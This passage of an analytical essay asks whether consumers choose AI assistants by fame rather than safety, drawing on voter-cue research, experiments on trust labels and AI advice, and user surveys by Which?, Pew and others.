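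Suppose a voter compared candidates A and B on crime and on union endorsements. A scores 0.6 and −0.2, which averages 0.2, and B scores 0.1 and 0.7, which averages 0.4. Candidate C, whom she never read about, would have scored 0.9 and 0.5, which averages 0.7. Her correct vote is C, and if she votes for B, she has made a mistake she has no way of noticing.

The same method would work poorly for assistants. By this rule, a buyer who never compares two assistants on safety doesn't care about safety, so the measure would leave it out and might count her choice as correct. Neglect could never count as an error under this method. Lau and Redlawsk had a second measure that would avoid this problem. In two of the experiments, they showed people all the information about the candidates after the primary and let them judge whether they had voted correctly. The two measures gave very similar results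 for candidates. A researcher could do the same with assistants by showing users the providers' safety records after they have chosen and asking whether they would still make the same choice.

In earlier work, Lau and Redlawsk had estimated that about 75 per cent of voters in recent presidential elections voted correctly. Choosing between two candidates by coin toss would give 50 per cent, so this is about halfway between guessing and a perfect score.

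The experiments covered five shortcuts: the candidate's party, ideology, endorsements, poll results and appearance. Nearly everyone used all five to some extent. To find out whether the shortcuts helped, Lau and Redlawsk analyzed 254 votes in the primaries, comparing people who relied on them heavily with people who did not. Heavy users were about 20 percentage points more likely to vote correctly among people who knew and followed politics well, but about 21 points less likely among those who did not.

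Lau and Redlawsk's explanation is that a label is only as useful as what a person can infer from it. Someone who follows politics can infer a candidate's probable views on a dozen issues from the word "Republican", while someone who doesn't may infer the wrong views or none. The same could be true of an independent audit of an AI assistant. The procurement officer may know that an audit of data storage has no bearing on the quality of medical advice, while the woman with the blood pressure tablets might think it certifies that the assistant is safe in general.

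Relying on party labels can mislead politically knowledgeable people too. In one general election, some people faced an opposing candidate who held very liberal views on some issues and very conservative views on others. When the opponent was typical of his party, knowledgeable people who relied on party labels had an 81 per cent chance of voting correctly, compared with 55 per cent for those who did not. When the opponent was unusual, relying on the label lowered their chance from 77 to 58 per cent. A well-informed buyer who trusts an AI provider's reputation for caution could make the same mistake if one of its products is an exception.

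People chose how much to use the shortcuts, so part of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses them. A more important limit for the question of prominence is that the score behind the 20-point and 21-point differences included only party, ideology and endorsements. Lau and Redlawsk left out polls because they had given all the candidates similar support, to keep it believable that any of them could win, so following the polls couldn't help anyone much. Their best-known result is about labels and advice, and doesn't test what happens when people follow the crowd.

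Poll results made up 12 per cent of everything participants in the experiments opened, more than any of the other shortcuts. This is weak evidence that people look for popularity, because the computer offered polls often, as real news coverage does, and people clicking at random would have opened about as many. Lau and Redlawsk expected polls to be especially useful for cutting a long list of candidates down to a short one, which is the filtering account of prominence. But people relied on polls more when their party had two candidates than when it had four. That counts a little against filtering, although people may have given up on polls that showed no clear leader.

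### How much ignorance costs

In *Uninformed Votes*, a 1996 article on presidential elections, Larry Bartels had already challenged the optimistic view that shortcuts make up for missing knowledge. If they did, well-informed and poorly informed people who were otherwise alike should have had the same preferences. According to Lau and Redlawsk, Bartels found differences between them that were large enough to matter politically. Burnett and colleagues add that people in his study who knew less about the candidates voted against their own policy preferences more often.

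Bartels and Lupia studied very different choices, which may explain some of the disagreement. But the difference does not obviously support the optimistic view that cues can replace knowledge. Presidential elections give voters about as many cues as any choice they face, including party labels, endorsements and months of coverage. If ignorance still changes votes there, cues are unlikely to fully replace knowledge where they are scarcer and less reliable.

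If half of the confused voters wrongly pick one candidate and half wrongly pick the other, their mistakes cancel out and the better informed still decide the result. Lau and Redlawsk argue that this works only if the mistakes are random, and that news coverage pushes many people towards the same ones. Their argument applies more strongly to assistants. If uninformed buyers all go by fame, their mistakes favour the same few companies, whereas random guesses would be spread across many. Even if the mistakes did cancel out, that wouldn't help the woman with the tablets, who has to live with her own choice.

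### What a familiar name does

The studies described so far concern cues with some political content, but the political scientists Cindy Kam and Elizabeth Zechmeister tested the effect of a name alone. In laboratory experiments, they flashed an invented candidate's name on a screen too briefly for people to notice it. People exposed to the name supported the candidate more than people who were not. According to Kam (2013), this happened only in races where voters had very little else to go on, though she points out that most decisions voters face are like that.

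Kam and Zechmeister then tried it in a real local election in Nashville. WPLN, the local public radio station, reported that they put up four yard signs with a made-up name near an elementary school, and that parents received an online survey three days later. According to WHYY's *Campaign signs influence how we vote more than you might realize*, the name was Ben Griffin, and the survey listed him with five real candidates and another invented one. Parents had to choose their top three for the council. About a quarter of those who drove past the signs included Griffin, roughly ten percentage points more than among parents who didn't.

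That is a striking result for four signs, but Griffin remained unpopular even among the parents who saw them. His support stayed below the 43 per cent he would have received if everyone had picked three of the seven names at random, so most parents evidently had some reason to prefer the other candidates. Which parents saw the signs depended on their routes to school rather than on assignment by the researchers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Ticking a name in a survey also takes less thought than voting for it.

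People in Kam and Zechmeister's study thought that a candidate with a familiar name had a better chance of winning, and this belief seems to have drawn their support. Kam describes it as jumping on a bandwagon. The effect of the familiar name faded when people learned that one of the candidates already held the office. This may be because they had been treating familiarity as evidence that a candidate could win, and being in office is much better evidence. Or incumbency may simply have given them something more relevant to think about.

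An assistant doesn't need a majority to be useful, so it is not obvious what viability would mean for one. The nearest equivalent is probably the chance that the product will still exist, and still be improving, in a few years. The procurement officer has good reason to care about this, because moving four thousand employees to a new system is expensive. Using what everyone else uses also has practical benefits, such as colleagues who can explain it and software that works with it. The woman, who can switch in an afternoon, has much less reason to worry about whether a provider will survive.

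None of these beliefs is about safety. They have some bearing on it, because a provider that runs out of money may stop fixing security faults or sell the data it holds. But a provider that is sure to survive can still be careless. If buyers treat fame as Kam and Zechmeister's voters did, they take it as a sign that a provider will last. A survey that asked only whether people "trust" a famous assistant would not distinguish this belief from a belief that the assistant is safe.

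### Names in the news and on social media

The Nashville signs carried no information, while most people hear about AI companies through news or posts that do. Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues ran four experiments closer to that situation in *Headlines win elections* (2023). Online participants paged through 40 issues of a newspaper from an imaginary country. They were asked to follow five share prices on each page and offered a 50-cent bonus for picking the best performer at the end. Each page also had a headline that mentioned a politician called either Smith or Jones. One name, chosen at random, appeared far more often than the other. Afterwards, participants had to say which of the two they would elect as the country's leader.

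When the headlines were neutral or mildly positive, 82 per cent of 88 people voted for the name they had seen more often. When the headlines were an even mixture of good and bad news, 63 per cent of 144 people did. In another experiment, the second name did not appear until the vote, and 69 per cent of 143 people chose the name they had seen. The recognition heuristic describes this last case, but people chose the familiar name much less often than they chose the familiar cities in Goldstein and Gigerenzer's football test.

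When all the news was clearly bad, the more frequently mentioned name lost its advantage. Of 89 people, 42 per cent chose it, which is not reliably different from an even split, so the experiment can't show that bad publicity made people avoid the name.

In the two experiments that used balanced news, people rated the politician they had read about more as more active and assertive than the other, and the activity rating partly predicted their vote. Pfister and colleagues did not ask about honesty, care or viability. An impression of energy might help a company sell software, but it would be odd to take it as a sign that the company is careful.

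These participants were paying attention to something else, knew nothing about either politician and had to pick one. The result probably applies better to someone choosing between two unfamiliar apps than to someone who has used ChatGPT for a year. Exposure on social media may also influence votes less than exposure in the news. Pfister and colleagues cite a field experiment in which following a politician on Twitter for a month made people feel more warmly towards the politician but had no detectable effect on how they voted. Pfister and colleagues suspect that people discount messages they recognise as campaigning, which would give news coverage an advantage over a company's own posts. Both studies concern how often people see a name, which is only one part of prominence. Neither varied how popular a candidate appeared to be, for instance by changing the displayed follower count.

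### When voters get better information

If people rely on weak cues because they have nothing better, a little relevant information should make a large difference. *Voting Can Be Hard, Information Helps* (Crowder-Meyer, Gadarian and Trounstine, 2019) reports this result from several experiments on the kind of local and primary elections in which voters may see only a list of names. People inferred race, ethnicity and sex from the names, and were less likely to vote for candidates of colour and more likely to vote for women. When the researchers added a little information, such as each candidate's occupation, these effects almost disappeared, even among people with strong racial or gender prejudices.

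The result fits Kam and Zechmeister's finding on incumbency, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants to show buyers safety information. But an occupation such as teacher or accountant is a single familiar word, printed beside the name when people choose. A rate of harmful answers on a medical test is much harder to interpret without knowing what the test involved and how other assistants did. The studies of voters suggest that information displaces a weak cue if people can use it immediately, but they don't show whether it does so when people first have to work out what it means.

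Voters can also look for information themselves. Bernhard and Freeder (2018), in *The More You Know*, asked what they would look for. In three online surveys during 2016, they presented 3,678 respondents with an invented candidate for an office that ranged from city clerk to president. Each respondent typed in three things they would want to know before voting. The researchers sorted 12,045 requests by subject and judged whether each was likely to help.

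People asked most often about policy. They asked least often about a candidate's age, race, sex or religion, although some respondents may have been reluctant to admit an interest in these. None of the main categories of request covered a candidate's popularity or chance of winning, which is weak evidence against the idea that people seek out information about popularity. They may pick it up without looking for it, as the parents in Nashville did.

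Bernhard and Freeder counted a request as unhelpful if it was irrelevant to the job, too vague to produce a useful answer, or impossible to check in a short search. For example, asking how a candidate will "improve the city" is vague, and honesty is hard to verify from a voter guide. Respondents who answered all five political knowledge questions correctly were less likely to make such requests than those who answered none correctly. The gap was about 14 percentage points for things they couldn't check, 10 for irrelevant things and 6 for vague ones. But about 65 per cent of the knowledgeable respondents still made at least one unhelpful request, compared with 80 per cent of the least knowledgeable. Respondents made worse requests about obscure offices, such as comptroller, where even knowledgeable people were as vague as everyone else.

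Judging an assistant's safety is more like judging a comptroller than a president, because few people know what doing the job well involves. The question "Is it safe?" is vague, and "Can I trust the company?" is hard to check. It would be more useful to ask whether anyone outside the company has tested how often the assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines, but thinking of that question takes a fair amount of knowledge. The less knowledgeable respondents were also less likely to say they needed more information before deciding, so the people with the most to learn may be the least inclined to search.

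Bernhard and Freeder then asked respondents to imagine that one of their three searches had turned up something encouraging or disappointing. People were much more certain that they would reject the candidate after disappointing news than that they would support him after encouraging news, especially if the news concerned the first thing they had asked about. Bernhard and Freeder call this the deal-breaker heuristic, because people seem to search for a reason to rule a candidate out. The manuscript of *The More You Know* reports roughly 900 answers in each of the four groups. Respondents never saw actual information, and imagining a disappointment is easier than deciding how bad a real one is.

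### What to expect of people choosing assistants

If buyers resemble these voters, a familiar name should help most when someone is choosing between products she has never used. It should matter less as she gets to know them, since Kam and Zechmeister found an effect only where people had little else to go on. But using an assistant teaches her far more about its writing than about its safety, so she still knows roughly as little about its safety as a voter knows about a candidate for comptroller. The name may therefore influence her opinion of the writing less over time while it continues to shape her opinion of the safety, if she has one.

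How information is presented should also matter. In one of Lau and Redlawsk's experiments, participants who could consult all the information in a fixed table at their own pace used all five shortcuts much less than those who saw it scroll past. Part of the difference may reflect what the scrolling screen showed most often. Still, a buyer who compares assistants side by side would probably rely less on the name than one who hears about them in a social media feed, even if both had access to the same facts.

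Showing a simple safety rating when people choose an assistant should make them rely less on a famous name, just as showing candidates' occupations made voters rely less on race and sex. The effect should be larger for people who understand the rating, and Lau and Redlawsk's results suggest the rating might mislead some of the others. If buyers use fame mainly to judge whether a provider will last, then evidence about its finances should also make them rely less on fame, especially for a city signing a three-year contract rather than someone paying by the month.

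The predictions about bad news depend on how people come across it. Someone who looks up an assistant's record and finds a leak of private conversations would probably treat it as a deal-breaker and move on to the next name. Someone who only sees the headline while reading about something else may behave more like the participants in the newspaper experiments, for whom bad coverage erased the advantage of a familiar name and left the choice close to even. Since few people look up safety records, a well-known provider could lose fewer customers than the deal-breaker experiment would suggest, even if a scandal stayed in the news for weeks.

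## Experiments on popularity, safety labels and trust in AI advice

People can often try a product before they commit to it, whereas voters can't try out a candidate before an election. An experiment with unknown songs found that popularity mattered a good deal even when people could judge the songs for themselves.

### Download counts and hit songs

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) set up a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands. Most of the participants came from a site popular with American teenagers. After rating a song, they could download it. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided these visitors into eight "worlds", and each saw only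 the download counts from their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so it had eight separate chances to become a hit.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first version, with 7,149 people, showed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second, with 7,192 people, listed them in a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, much like an app store's chart. In both versions, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs in all eight worlds than among people who couldn't see the counts. Each song's share of the downloads also varied more from one world to another than luck alone would explain. Both effects were larger in the second version.

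A song's quality still affected how well it did. Salganik and colleagues measured quality by the song's share of downloads among people who couldn't see download counts. The best songs on this measure rarely did badly in the eight worlds and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could have almost any result.

The larger effects in the second version are hard to interpret. Sorting the list put the most popular songs at the top, so some visitors may have clicked on the first song without caring how many others had downloaded it. The audience had also changed, from 36 per cent female to 74 per cent. Whether position or popularity drives downloads may not matter to a company trying to climb an app chart, but it does matter for the claim that people treat popularity as evidence.

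Much of the counts' influence probably came from steering people towards certain songs to try. Visitors listened to fewer than four songs on average, and at least half listened to no more than one, so most of the decision was what to try. Once people had listened, they downloaded at about the same rate whether or not they saw the counts. In the first version, they downloaded after 30 per cent of listens with the counts and 29 per cent without; in the second, the rates were 40 and 39 per cent. The counts could still have raised the rate for popular songs and lowered it for unpopular ones, but there is no sign in these totals that they made people less choosy overall.

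An assistant that wrote badly would probably struggle to become a lasting hit, as the worst songs did. But the experiment gives no reason to expect an unsafe assistant to fail in the same way, because users learn so little about safety from a short trial.

*Leading the Herd astray* tested whether false popularity can become real. In a similar music market with 12,207 participants, the researchers displayed the songs' popularity in reverse, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole. A provider that exaggerated its early user numbers might gain real users in the same way.

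To check that the bands in their music market were unknown, Salganik and colleagues asked visitors about some similar bands and an invented one, Peter on Fire. About 14 per cent said they had heard of Peter on Fire, and another 2 per cent said they knew it pretty well. A survey of which assistants people recognise should probably include an invented one to measure this kind of false recognition.

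### The same answer under another name

Researchers can test the effect of a provider's name by showing people identical answers under different names. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) used this method with language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, as judges instead of people. False names shifted the models' preference votes by up to 50 percentage points and their quality ratings by up to 12. The name Claude consistently raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, regardless of the text.

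Models learn about names from their training, so these results can't show how a human buyer would react. They do suggest that a study should ask people to choose between answers as well as rate them, because when two answers are nearly equal, a slight preference for one name can decide the choice while hardly changing the scores.

### Safety labels

If people neglect safety, a safety label shouldn't change what they choose. Several experiments have tested whether labels change people's opinions, which are easier to change than their choices.

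An early experiment, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023), surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each participant picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust AI for each. They then read about a real Swiss label for digital services and rated the same AI again as if it had earned the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones, and willingness to use the AI rose by about eight and five points respectively.

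These increases may overstate the label's effect. The same people rated the AI before and after being told about a label, all within a 15-minute survey, and could easily guess why they had been told about it. No comparison group rated the AI twice without being told about a label.

The label could also mislead people about what the auditors had checked. Its 35 criteria cover security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, but "reliability" includes keeping the service running, and users can't learn from it how often the AI is right. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, some of whom noticed that accuracy was missing and worried about "blind trust". They wanted an independent body to award the label. Many interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) also liked the idea of a central issuer.

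de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of repeated ratings by assigning people at random to see a label or not. Their first experiment had 128 participants, recruited through social media and direct messages, who imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system called MyJob to screen applicants. People who saw a label for trustworthy AI scored about one point higher on seven-point scales of trust and intention to use the system. In a second experiment with 232 people, a simple label raised intention to use by 2.2 points, and a label that also listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI raised it by 2.5.

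The third experiment used a larger sample of 846 people, chosen to represent the British population, so it probably gives a better idea of how the public would react. The more detailed label raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point but intention to use by only about half a point. The effect was similar for job applications and music recommendations. People who had seen a labelled system also trusted unlabelled systems less.

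Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, found no such benefit. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited 100,000 euros and could let a bank's adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no assurance about its quality. A second got an AI certified by TÜV, a body known in Germany for inspecting cars. A third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that the AI worked correctly, and the last group got a certified human adviser.

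Average trust in the AI was 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. People handed over about 51,700, 54,500 and 56,000 euros respectively, differences that could easily be due to chance. The amounts varied so much within each group of about 130 people that the study could have missed a real effect of several thousand euros. Participants who read about the proof felt they understood the adviser better but didn't trust it more.

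Tausch and colleagues told participants that certification did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. This is true of many certificates, but saying so may make them less persuasive, which may explain some of the disagreement with the other label studies.

Participants then learned that their investment had either gained 10 per cent a year for five years or lost 3 per cent a year. This changed their trust substantially, even though the description attributed the result partly to the market. People seem to give more weight to an outcome they can see than to a guarantee about how a system works.

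*The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing safety information against publicity. One hundred German-speaking adults rated 16 smart fridges and voice assistants from invented brands. Some products had a red, yellow or green light for trustworthiness, and others had no label. Half also came with an advertising line such as "Listens. Thinks things through."

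Greener lights strongly increased trust and intention to use the product, and participants said they would pay more for a better rating. The advertising had no effect, even on products without a label. But the advertising was only a vague slogan for an unknown brand, so this doesn't show that safety ratings would outweigh the appeal of a well-known one. Participants had also just read an explanation of the lights, which were the most informative thing to compare across the products they saw. Shoppers who hadn't read it might pay the lights much less attention.

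The lights had a stronger effect on people who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, which fits what Lau and Redlawsk found among voters.

Participants rated unlabelled products about the same as those with a yellow light. If real buyers do the same, a provider that expects a red light has a good reason to avoid a voluntary scheme. The British experiment suggests that certified competitors would reduce the advantage of being unlabelled, but only if buyers see them.

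In all four studies, people rated products or said what they would do, but none had to choose between two products and then use the one they chose. Of the Swiss participants, 81 per cent said they would prefer an AI with a label, but they didn't have to give up a famous name or a lower price to get it. The next section covers a choice experiment on privacy features from *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026), and a later section covers the certificates that organisations ask for when they buy.

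### Advisers that are always wrong

Labels would matter less if people could learn from using an assistant whether to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, true or false.

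In the first four conversations, the adviser was right every time for some participants and wrong every time for others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers counted how many people it persuaded. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others never did.

| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Won over by an adviser that had always been right | Won over by an adviser that had always been wrong |
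|---|---|---|---|
| First, 123 students | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second, 128 students | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third, conversations only | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third, conversations only | No | 38% | 48% |

The third experiment is the most convincing because it randomly assigned its 420 students to get feedback on their answers or not. It ended with the question that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. Students were 95 per cent sure of that answer on average, yet an adviser that had always been wrong talked nearly half of those without feedback out of it. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that bad advisers are more persuasive. About half of the students saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. They changed their minds much less often, but they too learned to distrust a bad source only when they had feedback.

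In the second experiment, participants who never learned the answers still noticed some of the bad adviser's errors and rated it as wrong more often than the good one. They also resisted its advice more in the early conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about. But in the last conversation, about a question they were unsure of, they followed its advice as readily as people with a good adviser did. Similarly, someone might notice her AI assistant making mistakes about her own job and still believe what it tells her about medicine.

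In the fourth experiment, 386 people recruited online either advised another participant or received advice from a person or a language model. The model persuaded people 83 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the human advisers. It was already more persuasive in the first conversation, before it had a track record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advice and lose it when they find out about errors. Much of users' trust in an assistant may therefore be there from the start, though good service may add to it. The adviser had no brand name, so the experiment can't show whether a famous provider gets more initial trust than an obscure one.

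In some ways, the test made bad advice harder to spot than it is in ordinary use. Assistants don't usually have instructions to defend a wrong answer, and their users can look things up or ask someone else. But real assistants are wrong much less often, which makes a bad one harder to identify. If people learned so little from four wrong answers out of four without feedback, they would learn even less from one dangerous answer in ten thousand.

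### A direct test of fame against safety

None of these experiments varied prominence and safety record together. The music market experiment varied popularity but gave no safety information, while the label studies used products that nobody had heard of. A better test would offer each participant two assistants with invented names, both running on the same model so that they write equally well. The experimenters would pick one at random to look famous, giving it a large user count and frequent mentions in a news feed that the participant reads beforehand. They would separately randomize whether an independent tester's safety rating appears beside each assistant and whether that rating is good or poor.

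Participants would then choose one of the two and spend a month using it for their own letters and questions. If fame had no influence, about half would choose the famous assistant when the ratings were equal or absent. The three explanations of why people use well-known assistants predict different results.

| What participants see | If fame only filters | If people infer safety from fame | If people neglect safety |
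|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | About half choose the famous assistant | More than half | Any share |
| Good ratings for both | About half | Closer to half than without ratings | Same share as without ratings |
| Poor rating for the famous one, good for the other | Well under half | Well under half | Same share as without ratings |

People who neglect safety may still choose the famous assistant because they expect it to write better or last longer. The share in the first row could therefore be anything, so the test depends on whether ratings change that share.

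Suppose 70 per cent of people choose the famous assistant when there are no ratings, and 60 per cent choose it when both assistants have good ratings. The researchers would need only about 350 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance threshold.

Such a drop might only mean that the ratings had distracted people from the user count. Researchers could check this by showing another group ratings for something unrelated to safety, such as speed. If the user count lost just as much influence in that group, people probably hadn't been using it to judge safety. The researchers should also ask about safety only after people have chosen, because asking earlier would remind them to think about it.

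A comparison of two assistants side by side can't show much about how people filter their options, since participants have to consider both. To study filtering, the researchers could give another group a list of twenty assistants and record which ones they open before choosing. The music market suggests that many would open only one or two.

An hour of made-up news about assistants with invented names can't reproduce years of hearing about ChatGPT. Real names would bring in that history, but also everything else people know about the products, including how well each one writes.

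## What users say about why they chose their assistant

Surveys of people who already use ChatGPT or Gemini reflect all of that history, but they depend on people knowing their own reasons. In Kam and Zechmeister's laboratory, people supported candidates whose invented names they hadn't noticed seeing, so they could hardly have given the name as a reason. If many users say they chose an assistant because it was well known, fame probably played a part, but it may have played a part even if few say so.

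### Free, well known or already there

Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* addresses the question most directly. In September 2025, the British consumer organisation surveyed 4,189 UK adults about the AI tools they used to search for information. It asked the users of each tool why they had started using it, and let them give several reasons.

The most common reason users gave for choosing each tool was that it was free. This may explain why people use an AI tool at all, but it doesn't explain why they use one rather than another, because the main assistants all have free versions.

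Users' other reasons varied by assistant. Of 1,901 ChatGPT users, 46 per cent said they took it up because it was well known and 37 per cent because they were curious. Of Microsoft Copilot users, 34 per cent said they had already used it at work. Some 27 per cent of Gemini users and 26 per cent of Meta AI users said it was the default in an app they were using, so some of them may never have compared it with another assistant.

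Only 28 per cent of ChatGPT's users mentioned the quality of its results, as did 20 per cent of Copilot's and 19 per cent of Meta AI's. Fame seems to matter more than quality in these responses, which were about why people started using a tool. People can't judge a tool's answers before trying it, so quality may matter much more to whether they keep using it.

Users could also tick "It was well known" because they had heard of nothing else, because they expected a popular tool to write well, or because they thought an unsafe tool wouldn't have so many users. There is some evidence of filtering among people who did not use ChatGPT, since 15 per cent of them had never heard of it and another 20 per cent said they didn't know enough about it. But the most common reason, which 40 per cent gave, was that they didn't use any AI.

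### Where people hear about AI tools

The best available figures on how people hear about AI assistants cover AI tools in general. *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025) reports a January 2025 survey of 4,000 UK internet users, which a research firm ran for the DRCF, a group of four regulators. Of those who had heard of at least one tool, 30 per cent said they had found out about such tools from social media, 28 per cent from their own internet searches, 27 per cent from the news, 23 per cent from friends or family, 20 per cent from online advertising and 13 per cent from colleagues.

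Social media was the most common answer by a narrow margin, though most people didn't mention it. People under 35 named it more often, while those aged 55 and over were more likely to name the news. A fifth of people mentioned advertising, so providers evidently paid for some of their fame.

People could tick several sources, and the question covered every tool they had heard of, so the figures don't show how many ChatGPT users first heard of it through a social media post. They also don't show what the posts contained. A friend's screenshot of a funny answer and a report of a data leak would both count.

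People who used AI tools named 1.8 sources on average, compared with 1.2 for those who didn't. DRCF infers from this that online sources and personal recommendations may influence the decision to use a tool. Using a tool could also lead people to more sources, because someone who uses ChatGPT every day has more reason to notice posts about it.

Assistants that were about equally well known weren't always equally trusted. In the regulators' survey, 62 per cent of people had heard of Meta AI and 64 per cent of Gemini. But when Which? asked users how far they trusted each tool's answers, 60 per cent of Meta AI's users trusted them a fair amount or a lot, compared with 70 to 72 per cent of those who used ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. If people judged only by fame, they would have trusted Meta AI about as much as Gemini. Users may have judged by the answers they had seen, but ChatGPT came second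 to last when Which? tested the tools' answers, as a later section describes.

### Why recognition can't explain ChatGPT's lead

In June 2026, Zou surveyed 1,999 US adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Zou works for Profound, which sells software that helps companies track and improve how their brands appear in assistants' answers. Profound benefits if people rely on assistants, but it has no obvious reason to favour any particular one. Zou recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users nationally. A person's main assistant was the one they used for most of their tasks.

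| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant | Users as a share of those who had heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% | 87% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% | 81% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% | 43% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% | 44% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% | 26% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% | 29% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% | 22% |
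| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% | 22% |

Nearly everyone had heard of both ChatGPT and Gemini, but ChatGPT was the main assistant for more than twice as many people as Gemini. At most 4.2 per cent could have known ChatGPT without knowing Gemini, so the recognition heuristic could account for only a small part of the 33-point gap. Similarly, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI were about equally well known, but Claude was the main assistant for more than ten times as many people as Meta AI.

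Some of these differences come from what people use the assistants for. Claude was the main assistant for 33 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 39 per cent for ChatGPT. Others come from employers providing the assistant. Only 28 per cent of Copilot's paying users bought the plan themselves, compared with 79 per cent of ChatGPT's, which fits the British finding that many people first used Copilot at work.

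Fame could still play a large role. People can recognise both names but think of ChatGPT first. The figures also describe only what people know now. Someone who started with ChatGPT a few years ago may not have heard of any other assistant when she chose it. If she kept it out of habit, recognition would explain her first choice, but the table wouldn't show this.

Further down the table, recognition clearly limits what people can choose, since more than half of these users had never heard of Perplexity or of DeepSeek. But only about a fifth of those who had heard of Perplexity used it. If everyone had heard of it and taken it up at the same rate, its share of users would have risen from 10 to about 22 per cent, still far below Gemini's. Even that estimate is probably too high, because people who already know the name are likely to be keener on AI than the rest.

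Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 American adults in February for *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). About half (49 per cent) used chatbots. ChatGPT was the most widely used, by 44 per cent of all adults surveyed, followed by Gemini (24 per cent), Copilot (17), Meta AI (14), Grok (8) and Claude (6). ChatGPT also led in every age group.

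These figures suggest that Zou's participants used more assistants than most chatbot users do. Roughly nine in ten of Pew's chatbot users used ChatGPT, which is close to Zou's result, but only about half used Gemini and one in eight used Claude, compared with 77 and 34 per cent in Zou's sample. Some of the difference may reflect changes during the spring, which the next section covers, but people who take online surveys for money probably also try more software than most.

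### Does trust come before use or after it?

Zou also asked people to rank the providers they trusted most. Among those who knew of ChatGPT but didn't use it, 54 per cent put it in their top three. The equivalent figure was 60 per cent for Gemini and 41 per cent for Claude. Zou thinks ChatGPT and Gemini probably benefit from the fame of OpenAI and Google. This is roughly what the inference reading predicts, since people who weren't using an assistant trusted the better-known ones more.

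However, it is hard to say what score an assistant would get from people with no opinion of it. Participants had heard of about six of the eight assistants on average, and a random pick of three from those six would include any given one half the time. The groups also differ. Because so many people used ChatGPT, those who knew it but didn't use it made up only about 13 per cent of the sample, and some of them may have tried it and left. Finally, the ranking measures trust, which is not quite the same as safety.

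Among Claude's users, 76 per cent put it in their top three, 35 points more than among people who only knew of it. About 78 per cent of ChatGPT's users ranked it highly, 24 points more than among people who didn't use it. Zou concludes that challengers such as Claude have to earn trust through use, but the two assistants had won over about the same share of their users. Claude's gap is wider because fewer non-users ranked it highly.

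Self-selection could produce the whole gap in trust between people who use Claude and people who don't. Suppose 100 people have heard of Claude, and 56 of them would put it in their top three before anyone has tried it. If 33 of those 56 start using it, along with 10 of the other 44, then 33 of the 43 users trust it (77 per cent), compared with 23 of the 57 non-users (40 per cent). Zou found almost exactly these percentages, but in this example using Claude has changed nobody's mind. People who tried Claude and came to distrust it may also have stopped using it, which would raise the figure among those who stayed. Zou acknowledges that the survey can't show whether use raises trust or trust leads to use, and suggests giving people a trial or following them over time.

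Trust doesn't seem to have decided which assistant people used most. Of the 592 people who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT for trust, 59 per cent, or about 350, put Claude higher. Yet only about 140 people in the survey used Claude as their main assistant. So at least about 200 people trusted Claude more than ChatGPT but mainly used another assistant. They may have had good reasons, such as price or a feature that Claude lacked.

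### What people say they would pay for privacy

In the same survey, each participant chose six times between two imaginary subscription plans, and could also reject both. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on those conversations, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied these four features independently, so it is possible to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

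The analysis gives each plan a score, V, by adding up a weight for each feature it has and a weight for each dollar it costs. When people choose between plans A and B, the chance that they pick A is

e^V(A) ÷ [e^V(A) + e^V(B)]

Two plans with equal scores each have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. Dividing a feature's weight by the weight of one dollar gives the feature's value in dollars. For example, promising that no human would review conversations raised a plan's chance by 11.6 percentage points, and each extra dollar a month lowered it by about one point. A plan with that promise could therefore cost about 11 dollars more a month and be equally attractive.

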